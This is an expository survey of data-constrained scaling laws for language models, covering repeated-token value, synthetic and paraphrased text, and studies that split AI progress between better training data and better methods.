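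We can use the formula to find where a larger, lower-quality corpus overtakes a smaller, higher-quality one. Suppose a filtered corpus has 1 trillion tokens, each worth three ordinary tokens, and an unfiltered corpus has 60 trillion ordinary tokens. The table shows how much each corpus is worth to a model, in trillions of ordinary tokens. The third column assumes that repeats lose value faster, with R* = 4, which is closer to later measurements.

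| Tokens processed | Filtered, R* = 15 | Filtered, R* = 4 | Unfiltered, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 4 trillion | 11.2 | 9.3 | 4 |
| 10 trillion | 23.3 | 13.7 | 10 |
| 20 trillion | 35.3 | 14.9 | 20 |
| 50 trillion | 46.3 | 15.0 | 50 |

The unfiltered corpus overtakes the filtered one at about 46 trillion tokens if R* is 15, and at about 15 trillion if it is 4. In general the crossover comes near 3 × (1 + R*) passes over the filtered corpus, where 3 is the quality advantage. But a team should start using other text before then. After R repeats, another pass over the filtered corpus adds 3 × e^(−R/R*) per token. This falls below the value of a fresh ordinary token after R* × ln 3 repeats, which is about 16 repeats if R* is 15 and about 4 if it is 4.

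The example simplifies by treating quality as a fixed multiplier on the amount of data. Goyal and colleagues found that the effective amount of data alone cannot describe mixtures of good and poor subsets, because quality also changes how fast a model improves.

The formula also has no way to represent harm from repetition. It implies that extra passes can become useless but never make a model worse, while in practice a model can start to memorise its text and predict new text less well. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this cost by comparing repeated runs with runs of the same length on fresh text. The extra loss, in bits per byte, was close to

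0.02 × z^1.07, with z = extra passes × parameters / unique tokens

For a model with 300 million parameters and a budget of 6 billion tokens, four passes over 1.5 billion tokens give a z of 0.6 and an extra loss of about 0.01. Sixteen passes over 375 million tokens use the same compute but give a z of 12 and an extra loss of about 0.29, some 25 times as much.

In these experiments, a token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes at ordinary budgets, and after about ten when the model trained on 300 tokens per parameter.

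The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text and its order. After 16 passes, the loss on computer code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. Replaying each block of text several times in a row, instead of spacing out the passes, raised the loss by up to 0.46.

### Smaller models for longer, or larger models for fewer passes

When unique text is limited, a team can use extra compute to train a larger model or make more passes over the text. Muennighoff and colleagues advised using slightly more of the extra compute for passes. In their fitted formula, parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for the unique text lose value faster than repeated tokens do. They tested the advice with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOPs. A model trained for more passes, with 27% fewer parameters than under the Chinchilla rule, reached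 a lower loss than the Chinchilla-sized model.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. Their law adds an overfitting penalty to Chinchilla's formula, and in its simplest form the penalty is proportional to z. They used each of three laws to choose a model size and number of passes over the data, then trained the resulting models on 500 million unique tokens. The last figure in each cell is the perplexity.

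| Law used to choose | 10^19 FLOPs | 2 × 10^19 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh | 390 million parameters, 8 passes: 18.95 | 700 million, 10 passes: 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 550 million, 6 passes: 18.65 | 950 million, 7 passes: 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million, 5 passes: 18.48 | 2.2 billion, 3 passes: 17.73 |

With the two older laws, doubling the compute made the model worse. With the new law, it improved perplexity but slightly raised the average loss on 19 downstream tasks, from 1.30 to 1.34. That loss was still lower than those of the other two models at the larger budget.

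Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the 2023 analysis taking its constants from DeepMind's runs. Those constants explained 71% of the variation in the 2023 study's own single-pass runs, while refitted constants explained 99%. After the refit, extra parameters no longer lost value rapidly. This undermines the general advice to favour passes, but not the direct test at 25 billion tokens, which used far more text and compute than the 2026 runs.

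Part of the dispute comes from whether a study keeps the amount of unique text fixed as models grow. Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens. The loss was lowest after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters and after about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number of passes on web text stayed near four at every size. A larger model therefore needs fewer passes only if it has no more text than the smaller one.

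The best number of passes over the data also depends on weight decay. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. With 250 million unique tokens and 10^19 FLOPs, their law's best choice at 0.1 was a model with 3 billion parameters and two passes, which reached a perplexity of 23.13. At 1.0 it was a model with 1 billion parameters and six passes, which reached 20.34. Strong weight decay raised the loss in single-pass training, so it helps only when text is scarce and compute is plentiful.

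### When more compute stops buying a better model

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, set out a law that covers limited data directly. The loss rises with a quantity h, the sum of three terms:

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

N is the number of parameters, T the number of tokens processed including repeats, and D the number of unique tokens. The three terms represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. With unlimited compute, T can grow until the middle term vanishes. The other two pull in opposite directions as the model grows, and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best size:

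N* = (αa × D^δ / (γc))^(1/(α+γ))

Compute does not appear in this expression, so once training is long enough, only more unique data raises the best model size. A model larger than that does worse however long it trains. With constants that Bryant and Liu chose for illustration, ten times as much unique text makes the best model about 15 times as large.

Bryant and Liu fitted their law to nine sets of runs, then used it to predict held-out runs with more compute or more data. The law had a lower error than five earlier formulas in 16 of 18 tests, including both tests on the 2023 runs with repeated text. One of the two exceptions was on their own language models, where its error in predicting runs with larger budgets was more than twice that of Muennighoff's formula. They did not compare it with the law of Lovelace and colleagues.

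The constants hold for one training method, and better methods can raise the ceiling. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fixed the data at 200 million tokens and did not limit compute. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, as Bryant and Liu's law would predict. When they retuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes over the data at each size, the loss fell with every increase in size they tried. The best weight decay for the larger models was about 30 times the usual value.

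They also used ensembles, which average the predictions of several models of the same design trained separately from different random starting points. An ensemble of three models of 300 million parameters did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The table shows how much more text the usual recipe would need to match each result.

| Method on 200 million tokens | Text the usual recipe would need | Status |
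|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model of 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09 times | Trained |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 2.29 times | Extrapolated |
| Ensemble of five models of 1.4 billion parameters | 3.75 times | Trained |
| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited models | 5.17 times | Extrapolated |

The often-quoted 5.17-fold saving is therefore a limit that no real model reaches. Kim and colleagues found similar gains with up to 1.6 billion tokens and, extrapolating from their curves, predict that the gains persist beyond that. Their best ensemble did 9% better on three downstream tests than their best model without strong weight decay. Ensembles trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text beat the usual single pass over 73 billion.

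These gains take a great deal of compute. If each of the five models made 16 passes, as the researchers' tuning rule suggests, the ensemble processed 16 billion tokens. The same compute would train one model of that size on 16 billion fresh tokens, 80 times as much unique text as the ensemble trained on, so only a team without fresh text would have reason to prefer the ensemble. While text is plentiful, a method that needs less compute per token lets a team train on more text, as word2vec did. Once text runs short, the valuable methods use extra compute to learn more from the same text.

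### Synthetic text

A language model can also turn compute into data by writing text. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on their 200 million real tokens, mixed with text generated by an ensemble of eight models of that size. The trained model kept 83% of the ensemble's gain over a single model. Text from a single model of the same size also helped, even though that model had learned from the same 200 million tokens. Other researchers have warned that training on model output degrades models, and Kim and colleagues avoided this by keeping the real text in the mixture.

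Paraphrasing is more common. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) cites earlier studies that reported that rewriting web pages in structured styles sped up pretraining about threefold, and that a mixture with about 30% rewritten text sped it up 5 to 10 times. Qin and colleagues compared paraphrasing with plain repetition on the same source text. They used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite each document up to 16 times, for example as questions, tables or mathematics, and trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on the results.

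Qin and colleagues found that, at 20 fresh tokens per parameter, paraphrasing a corpus could extract more from it than repeating it for models below about 50 million parameters, while repetition was better above about 190 million. Extrapolating from their fitted law, they conclude that paraphrasing is ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more. They did not count the compute used to write the paraphrases, so the case for paraphrasing is even weaker at fixed compute.

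That extrapolation covers more than a tenfold increase in size, and the same law implies that repetition also loses value as models grow. Chai and Xiong found that the value of a repeated token barely depended on model size at the same number of tokens per parameter. They used measured loss curves, which are more reliable than a fitted formula for this purpose, but their main grid stopped at 361 million parameters. Qin and colleagues also used a single small paraphrasing model. A stronger one might help large models more, because it could add knowledge that the source documents lack.

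### How soon text runs short

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year web text grows by about 3% while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training once on D tokens takes about 0.3 × D² FLOPs, so a fourfold increase in compute doubles the text a compute-optimal model needs.

A run of 4.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, only about seven times Chinchilla's budget in 2022, would use up DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion tokens. Using up the whole unfiltered pool would take 1.7 × 10^28 FLOPs. If training compute grows fourfold a year, strict filtering therefore makes text run short six years sooner. Training on the text four times would delay either limit by about two years. Muennighoff and colleagues found that replacing up to half of the training text with code did not harm results on language tasks, so mixing in code would add roughly one more year.

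These dates are rough. The pool contains only Common Crawl pages from before 2023, not books or private collections, and developers can loosen a filter as their budgets grow. Developers need more text sooner if they train small models far past the compute-optimal point, as Meta did when it trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues cited a forecast that high-quality English text would run out by 2024, but Llama 3 came out that year, so such forecasts depend heavily on what counts as high quality.

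*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists languages other than English, high-quality code, mathematics and medicine as areas where text is already scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues report that filtering a large multilingual web collection leaves on the order of 100 million tokens for Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. A compute-optimal model trained once on that much text would have only about 7 million parameters. They cut the loss on 100 million tokens by more than half by training a larger model for more passes, using about 7,000 times the compute.

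## How much progress came from data and how much from methods

AI models have improved faster than growth in training compute alone would predict. Better text and better methods are two possible explanations, but for most of the past decade forecasters did not separate them. They estimated the growth in training compute from chips and training times and called the rest of the improvement algorithmic progress. If a new model matched last year's best with a third of the compute, they counted a threefold gain in algorithms, whether the developer had used a better optimizer or filtered more spam out of the training data.

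### Estimates from published models

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated the remainder for image classification. They collected about a hundred models published from 2012 on, with each model's accuracy on ImageNet, its training compute and its number of training images. They then fitted a formula:

accuracy = σ(c) × σ(d)

Here σ is the sigmoid function from word2vec's negative sampling, with values between 0 and 1. The number c rises with the logarithm of training compute and d with the logarithm of the number of images, so a model with too little compute or too few images does badly however much it has of the other. Both numbers also rise by a fixed amount each year, which is the estimate of algorithmic progress. One year raised c about as much as using 2.8 times the compute. The yearly rise in d was too small to distinguish from zero, so newer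 methods mostly saved compute and did little to improve results from a fixed set of images.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval from under 4 months to 25. The rate depends on the target accuracy. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012, and found that it halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu showed that halving times calculated this way fall from 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy to 0.7 months for a target of 88%. Early methods could not reach the hardest targets with any realistic amount of compute, so nearly all the progress on those targets is attributed to newer methods.

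They used Shapley values, a game theory technique for dividing a joint gain, to split the improvement from one model to another among its causes. Suppose a new algorithm alone would raise accuracy from 60% to 66%, more compute alone would raise it to 70%, and the two together would raise it to 80%. The algorithm adds 6 points if it comes before the extra compute and 10 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, 8 points. Compute gets the other 12. With three ingredients, there are six orders to average over.

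| Improvement | Algorithms | Compute | More images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI, which published the study, attributes roughly 45% of the progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. "Data" here means only the number of images, so any gain from training on the same number of better images would count as algorithmic.

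Two years later, Epoch AI applied the approach to language models. Its researchers gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known perplexity on Wikipedia text or on Penn Treebank, an older test collection. They started from Chinchilla's formula, dropped the floor and let both model size and data become more effective each year:

loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is time in years, a is the yearly growth rate in the effectiveness of each parameter, and b is the same rate for each token. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. In the fitted model, the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

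Extended over 2014 to 2023, that rate gives a gain of about 22,000 times. Actual training compute grew about a million times over the same period, so on a logarithmic scale compute accounts for slightly less than two thirds of the combined gain. Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain directly, since no two models in the collection reached equal perplexity with even a 10,000-fold difference in compute.

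In the Shapley split, scaling accounts for 60% to 95% of the improvement, depending on the pair of models. Between a recurrent network of 2012 and GPT-3, larger models account for 49%, more text for 32%, better use of data for 17% and better use of parameters for 2%. Better use of data is therefore nearly nine tenths of the algorithmic part, but this is not strong evidence for better data, because the formula does not separate better text from methods that learn more from the same text. Anson Ho, a lead author of the study, has since written that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain to parameters.

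The results also depend on the measure, which was how well these models predict Wikipedia and similar text. Training data selected to teach exam questions or code would improve that score little, even if it made the model far more useful.

### How weak the estimates are

Writing for Epoch AI in 2026, Ho gathered the published estimates of software progress, whose error bars run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Each estimate rests on few models because developers often do not publish their training compute and benchmarks stop being informative within a few years. In an extreme case, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that rate held for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million.

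Statistical models avoid such absurdities but need other assumptions. The language-model study assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given date, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Most estimates also miss much of what happens after pretraining.

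Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, is a gain of about 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He finds this suspicious because it implies a million-fold gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two models' designs do not differ nearly enough to make that plausible. He thinks the likely explanations are that much of the gain comes from better data and that a few methods save more compute in larger training runs.

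### What individual methods contribute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al.) tested the role of methods on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The experiments replaced one modern component at a time with its predecessor and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
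| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of token positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler rescaling formula | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Best learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

These gains overlap. Based on the separate results, undoing four of the changes together should have required 3.55 times as much compute, but curves fitted to runs of many sizes gave a factor of only 1.33. Individual training runs gave 2.7, so the overlap may be smaller than the curves suggest. Gundlach and his co-authors compare the problem to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts were built around a different engine. Testing components one at a time can therefore make each look more important than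 it was. *Cramming* found the same effect when restoring BERT's original training settings.

The transformer's advantage over recurrent networks, by contrast, grew with compute. The paper's revised version raises the figures at 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 FLOPs to 7.9 and 29 times. With C as compute, loss above the floor fell as C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the recurrent network, so the advantage grows roughly as C^0.39. The exponent was almost the same for an old-style transformer (−0.089) as for a modern one (−0.093), so the later refinements were worth about the same at every scale tested.

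At small budgets, even generous accounting leaves most of the 22,000 unexplained. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* multiplies its measured 7.9 by outside estimates of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the model for each token), 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers. The product is 76. The rest of the explanation relies on extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, a typical large budget of 2023 in the paper's trend:

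- The switch from recurrent networks to transformers gives 352 times.
- The correction of the split between model size and data, from OpenAI's rule to DeepMind's Chinchilla rule, gives 3.7 times.
- All the improvements that do not depend on scale give 2.6 times together.

The total is about 3,360, which is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. This estimate is fragile because none of the recurrent networks reached 10^17 FLOPs of training. Widening or narrowing the gap between the two slopes by a quarter, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOPs, gives a total between 485 and about 36,000.

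It is also odd to count the Chinchilla correction as a gain in method. By the formulas in the paper's appendix, a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs would train a model with about 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens under OpenAI's rule. Under DeepMind's rule, it would train a model with about 6 billion parameters on 370 billion tokens. The architecture, objective and optimizer are the same, but the second model trains on nearly nine times as much text. Calling the correction algorithmic is defensible because researchers had to discover the better rule, but a team without the extra text could not have used it. The correction makes up about 16% of the 3,360 on a logarithmic scale, and it belongs on the data side if the question is whether progress depends on text.

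The paper ran no experiments on datasets. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post that draws on it, similarly concludes that the transformer made a huge difference and that changes to the core methods since 2018 have added perhaps another factor of 10. Better data could also account for some of the progress.

### The argument that the remainder is mostly data

Millidge proposed in August 2025 that forecasters stop treating the remainder as one thing and track compute, algorithms and data separately. He thinks few recent methods have had a massive effect, the main one being reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which depends on good tasks. He lists the Muon optimizer and better mixture-of-experts designs among the minor methods, and he thinks better data matters far more than nearly all of them.

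He argues that forecasters miss the contribution of better data because developers never publish the comparison that would reveal it. A model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's text, repeated or extended to the necessary length, would do much worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark. No company has a reason to train such a model, so forecasters credit the difference to scale or to clever methods.

He argues that data matters so much because models learn common patterns first and rare ones later. Advanced mathematics is rare on the web, so a model trained on ordinary pages has to learn a great deal about gossip and forum slang before it learns any. If developers fill the training text with worked mathematics, a much smaller model can learn the subject. Developers coached the models for the test in this way, and he compares the result to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth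 century.

This comparison also shows the argument's main weakness, which is that "better data" is better only for chosen tasks. Millidge expects Llama 2 to beat the newer Qwen3 at predicting obscure forum posts from 2008, a skill with little practical value. Progress measured on the chosen tasks will therefore look faster than progress measured by the loss on a fixed sample of web text. Millidge described his evidence as "just vibes" and said he would bet heavily on data but could be wrong. Ho finds the argument persuasive but incomplete, because some estimates that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still showed very fast progress.

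### Seven recipes crossed with seven collections of text

In September 2026, Patel and Han published a close version of the crossed experiment that Millidge had suggested. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public collection of text and one open recipe, meaning the architecture, optimizer, initial values and training schedule. The recipes run from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. The collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and voted up, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

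Patel and Han trained models at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs. At each budget, they trained several model sizes for every combination of recipe and text, then picked the split between model size and training tokens that gave the lowest loss on held-out text from the same collection. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer and a context length of 2,048 tokens. They searched for good learning rates at five combinations of model size and training length, then set the rest with a fitted rule. They didn't do this for OLMo 2, because its developers had already published suitable values for small models.

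They scored each model by its average on the ten benchmarks, which are in English and fairly easy. They calculated compute multipliers from the smallest budget at which each newer recipe or collection matched the reference. For each point on the main curves, they trained at least three models with different random seeds.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute multiplier over six years | Per year, with error bars |
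|---|---|---|
| Newer text | 12.0 | 1.51 (1.45 to 1.57) |
| Newer recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) |

The figures for the separate changes are for the largest budget, and the six-year figure for both is the yearly rate compounded. Patel and Han summarise the result as 3.24 times more gain from data, which is the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7. Because multipliers compound, comparing their logarithms is fairer and makes the data gain 1.9 times as large.

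### The two gains overlap

If the gains were independent, using both the 2025 text and the 2025 recipe would reduce compute by a factor of about 44 (12.0 × 3.7). The measured factor was about a third of that. The credit given to each change therefore depends on the order in which the changes are added, as it did with the Shapley values. Both separate gains in the table are assumed to start from the 2019 recipe and text.

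| Order of adoption | Gain from text | Gain from recipe | Text's share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text first | 12.0 | 1.25 | 92% |
| Recipe first | 4.1 | 3.7 | 52% |
| Average of the two | 7.0 | 2.2 | 72% |

Changing the data helped more than changing the training recipe, whichever came first, but only slightly more when the recipe changed first. A team that already had the 2025 text gained only about 25% from six years of published recipe improvements.

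Patel and Han concluded that the gains are mostly independent. They fitted a formula to the 49 scores at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOPs in which each recipe and each collection adds a fixed number of points, and it explained 88% of the variation. But that figure mainly reflects how large the separate effects are, and the remaining 12% combines interactions between recipes and collections with noise from single runs. Even if gains in score add up, the reductions in compute may not multiply. The best combination needed only about 7 × 10^17 FLOPs to match the 2019 model's score at 10^19. If scores rise more steeply with compute when compute is this low, each further cut loses more points, so a given gain in points saves less compute.

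### What the small runs leave out

A compute-optimal model at 10^19 FLOPs, at 20 tokens per parameter, would have about 290 million parameters and train on 5.8 billion tokens, fewer than the 9 billion in OpenWebText, the smallest collection. OpenWebText was thus big enough for every run, and the larger size of the later collections made no difference, unless the best split of compute between parameters and tokens used more than about 49 tokens per parameter. The twelvefold gain therefore measures the effect of data quality, and the effect of data scale remains almost untested.

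This matters for large runs, in which developers have to repeat strictly filtered text. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company accounts for this when it tests changes on small models. Its large model passed over its code 2.3 times on average and over its science and mathematics text 2.1 times. In small tests, Reflection therefore cuts the available text in proportion to the length of the run, so that the small models repeat it about as often. Otherwise, a small model would see only fresh, high-quality tokens, and the filter would look better than it is. Patel and Han did not do this, but a gain measured on single-pass runs is still correct for teams with budgets of that size.

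Model size is a further problem. Reflection AI tests each change on a series of models with 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (those that process a given token) and has "found little signal" in models with fewer than 500 million. All the compute-optimal models in the crossed study were probably smaller than that. By the usual formula, pretraining Reflection's large model took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, roughly 330,000 times the largest budget Patel and Han used.

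Methods probably look worse at this scale than they would in a large run. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that differences between architectures can nearly disappear even with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, once researchers tune every model carefully. The transformer's advantage over recurrent networks also grew with compute, but the crossed study doesn't include that change because GPT-2 was already a transformer.

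Small experiments may overstate how much better data would help in a large run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites measurements at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOPs in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another. But in DataComp-LM's experiments, switching from one carefully filtered collection to another was still worth more than a doubling of compute for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained with about 10^22 FLOPs.

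The benchmark probably also favours data over methods. The Pile, a mixture of scientific papers, code, patents, legal opinions and web text, did worse than the much smaller OpenWebText. Patel and Han attribute this to the tests being English multiple-choice questions, on which patents and code are little help. They expect quite different text to work best on benchmarks for coding or problem-solving.

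Patel and Han also tuned only the peak learning rate, and they regard the true uncertainty about recipes as wider than their error bars. At 10^19 FLOPs, the GPT-NeoX recipe scored below the older GPT-2 recipe on the benchmarks, although it had a lower loss on a shared collection of web text. The GPT-3 recipe was unstable on the Pile. A recipe that does worse than its predecessor may only have needed better settings, and because the gains from methods were small, tuning could change them a lot.

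### A contest that holds the text fixed

Other evidence, from the public NanoGPT speedrun training contest, attributes the larger share to methods. The contest keeps the text and the rough model size the same. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates the FLOPs behind each record and compares them with GPT-2's original training. By this estimate, methods improved by a factor of about 1.61 a year from 2019 to 2026, or roughly 30 overall. Almost all of the speed-up during the contest came from using fewer FLOPs, while faster code contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

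Gundlach then estimated the contribution of data from later copies of GPT-2. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, with fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered web text. The original had processed about 100 billion, a three- to fourfold difference, and for the smallest GPT-2 the saving is about tenfold. Some of the saving comes from using fresh text and the right amount of it, because OpenAI had gone through its text perhaps ten times and had probably chosen a poor balance between model size and training tokens. Gundlach estimates the gain from data quality alone at two- to fourfold. He concludes that the data matters less than how developers use it, but he is more sympathetic to the data explanation for specialised benchmarks, such as hard mathematics.

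One estimate is that better methods gave a 30-fold gain and better text a 2- to 4-fold gain, while the crossed study found 3.7-fold from methods and 12-fold from text. Part of the difference comes from the measures. Contestants aim at a fixed loss on fixed text, where better methods help most, whereas filtered text does best on benchmarks that resemble it. Patel and Han also used published recipes with light tuning, while contestants have spent years tuning every detail of a single small run. Gundlach suspects that some of the contestants' tricks will not work on larger models. His explanation for the savings in the GPT-2 copies does not fit the crossed study, whose models did not have to repeat OpenWebText and had a good split for every collection. The twelvefold gain from text most likely comes from the selection of pages and how well they suit the ten benchmarks.

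Contests that let entrants change the training text give a figure closer to the crossed study's. In the related NanoChat speedrun, where the target is a benchmark score, *AutoData* (2026) reports that switching from FineWeb-Edu to the newer ClimbMix cut training time by about 27%. That single change made training nearly 1.4 times as fast, compared with the crossed study's multiplier of 1.51 a year.

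### Methods that make larger budgets usable

Patel and Han think research on methods mattered mainly because it let developers spend far more compute, and secondarily because it saved compute at a given budget. As models and runs grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory fills up and training becomes very slow. More stable placement of the rescaling steps, mixture-of-experts designs and faster attention code removed such obstacles. Patel and Han compare old recipes to a small sailboat and new ones to a container ship, which may be no faster but can carry thousands of tons through rough water.

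A compute multiplier can't measure this kind of gain, because a method that breaks down at a large budget never reaches the result to be matched. In small-scale experiments, Gundlach and his co-authors found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with plain gradient descent beyond a batch size of 128, although plain gradient descent needs only 1.67 times as much compute when it works. Reflection AI needed several changes to keep its large model stable, including a new rule for rescaling the running total that passes through the layers and a gradual slowing of the adjustments that spread work among the model's experts.

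Patel and Han add that filtering may matter less for big models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. This is speculative, because they trained no big models. Their first point has better support, but it makes the gains from compute and methods harder to separate. If new methods made a thousandfold larger run possible, a forecaster who multiplies compute by algorithmic gains will count the whole increase as compute growth and credit none of it to the methods.

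### What each reading implies for forecasts

If most measured gains come from a few methods whose advantage grows with compute, progress in methods would slow soon after growth in training budgets did, because some of the apparent progress comes from using old methods at a larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* illustrates this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same method. Their efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year when compared with recurrent networks, but stays constant at a factor of two when compared with ordinary transformers. Extrapolating the 63% growth after budgets stopped growing would predict gains that would not occur.

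On this reading, small developers also benefit less. At 10^16 FLOPs, the paper estimates a gain of perhaps 20 times from a decade of progress in methods, less than the 32 times expected from better chips under Moore's law. For a group with a small budget, the compute needed to copy a leading model would then fall more slowly than the usual estimate of three times a year.

If better text explains most of the gain, small groups benefit more, because anyone can download a published collection, and the savings in the crossed study appeared at budgets a university could afford. But the gains may not last, because most of the seven collections are selections from the same web archive. For data to keep contributing 1.51 times a year, the field would need new expert-written material or synthetic text, neither of which the study included. If the gain comes mostly from text selection, measured progress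 would also overstate progress on tasks that nobody selects text for.

The debate about automated AI research depends on the same question. Researchers who model a software intelligence explosion estimate how much AI software efficiency improves when cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, progress can sustain itself. Existing estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho notes that many of them assume threefold software progress a year, so his own guess of tenfold would raise them. But they also credit research effort with gains that may have come from larger training runs, and correcting for that would lower them. On balance, he now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before. Gains from better data could weaken that conclusion if they do not also depend on scale.

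All the experiments here concern pretraining, but Patel and Han believe that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning. Ho and a colleague estimated that, on some benchmarks, reinforcement learning improved early reasoning models as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. New training methods and new practice tasks arrived together in reinforcement learning, much as word2vec's faster training and larger text collection did in 2013. Nobody has yet published an experiment that tests the old and new methods and tasks in every combination to separate their effects.
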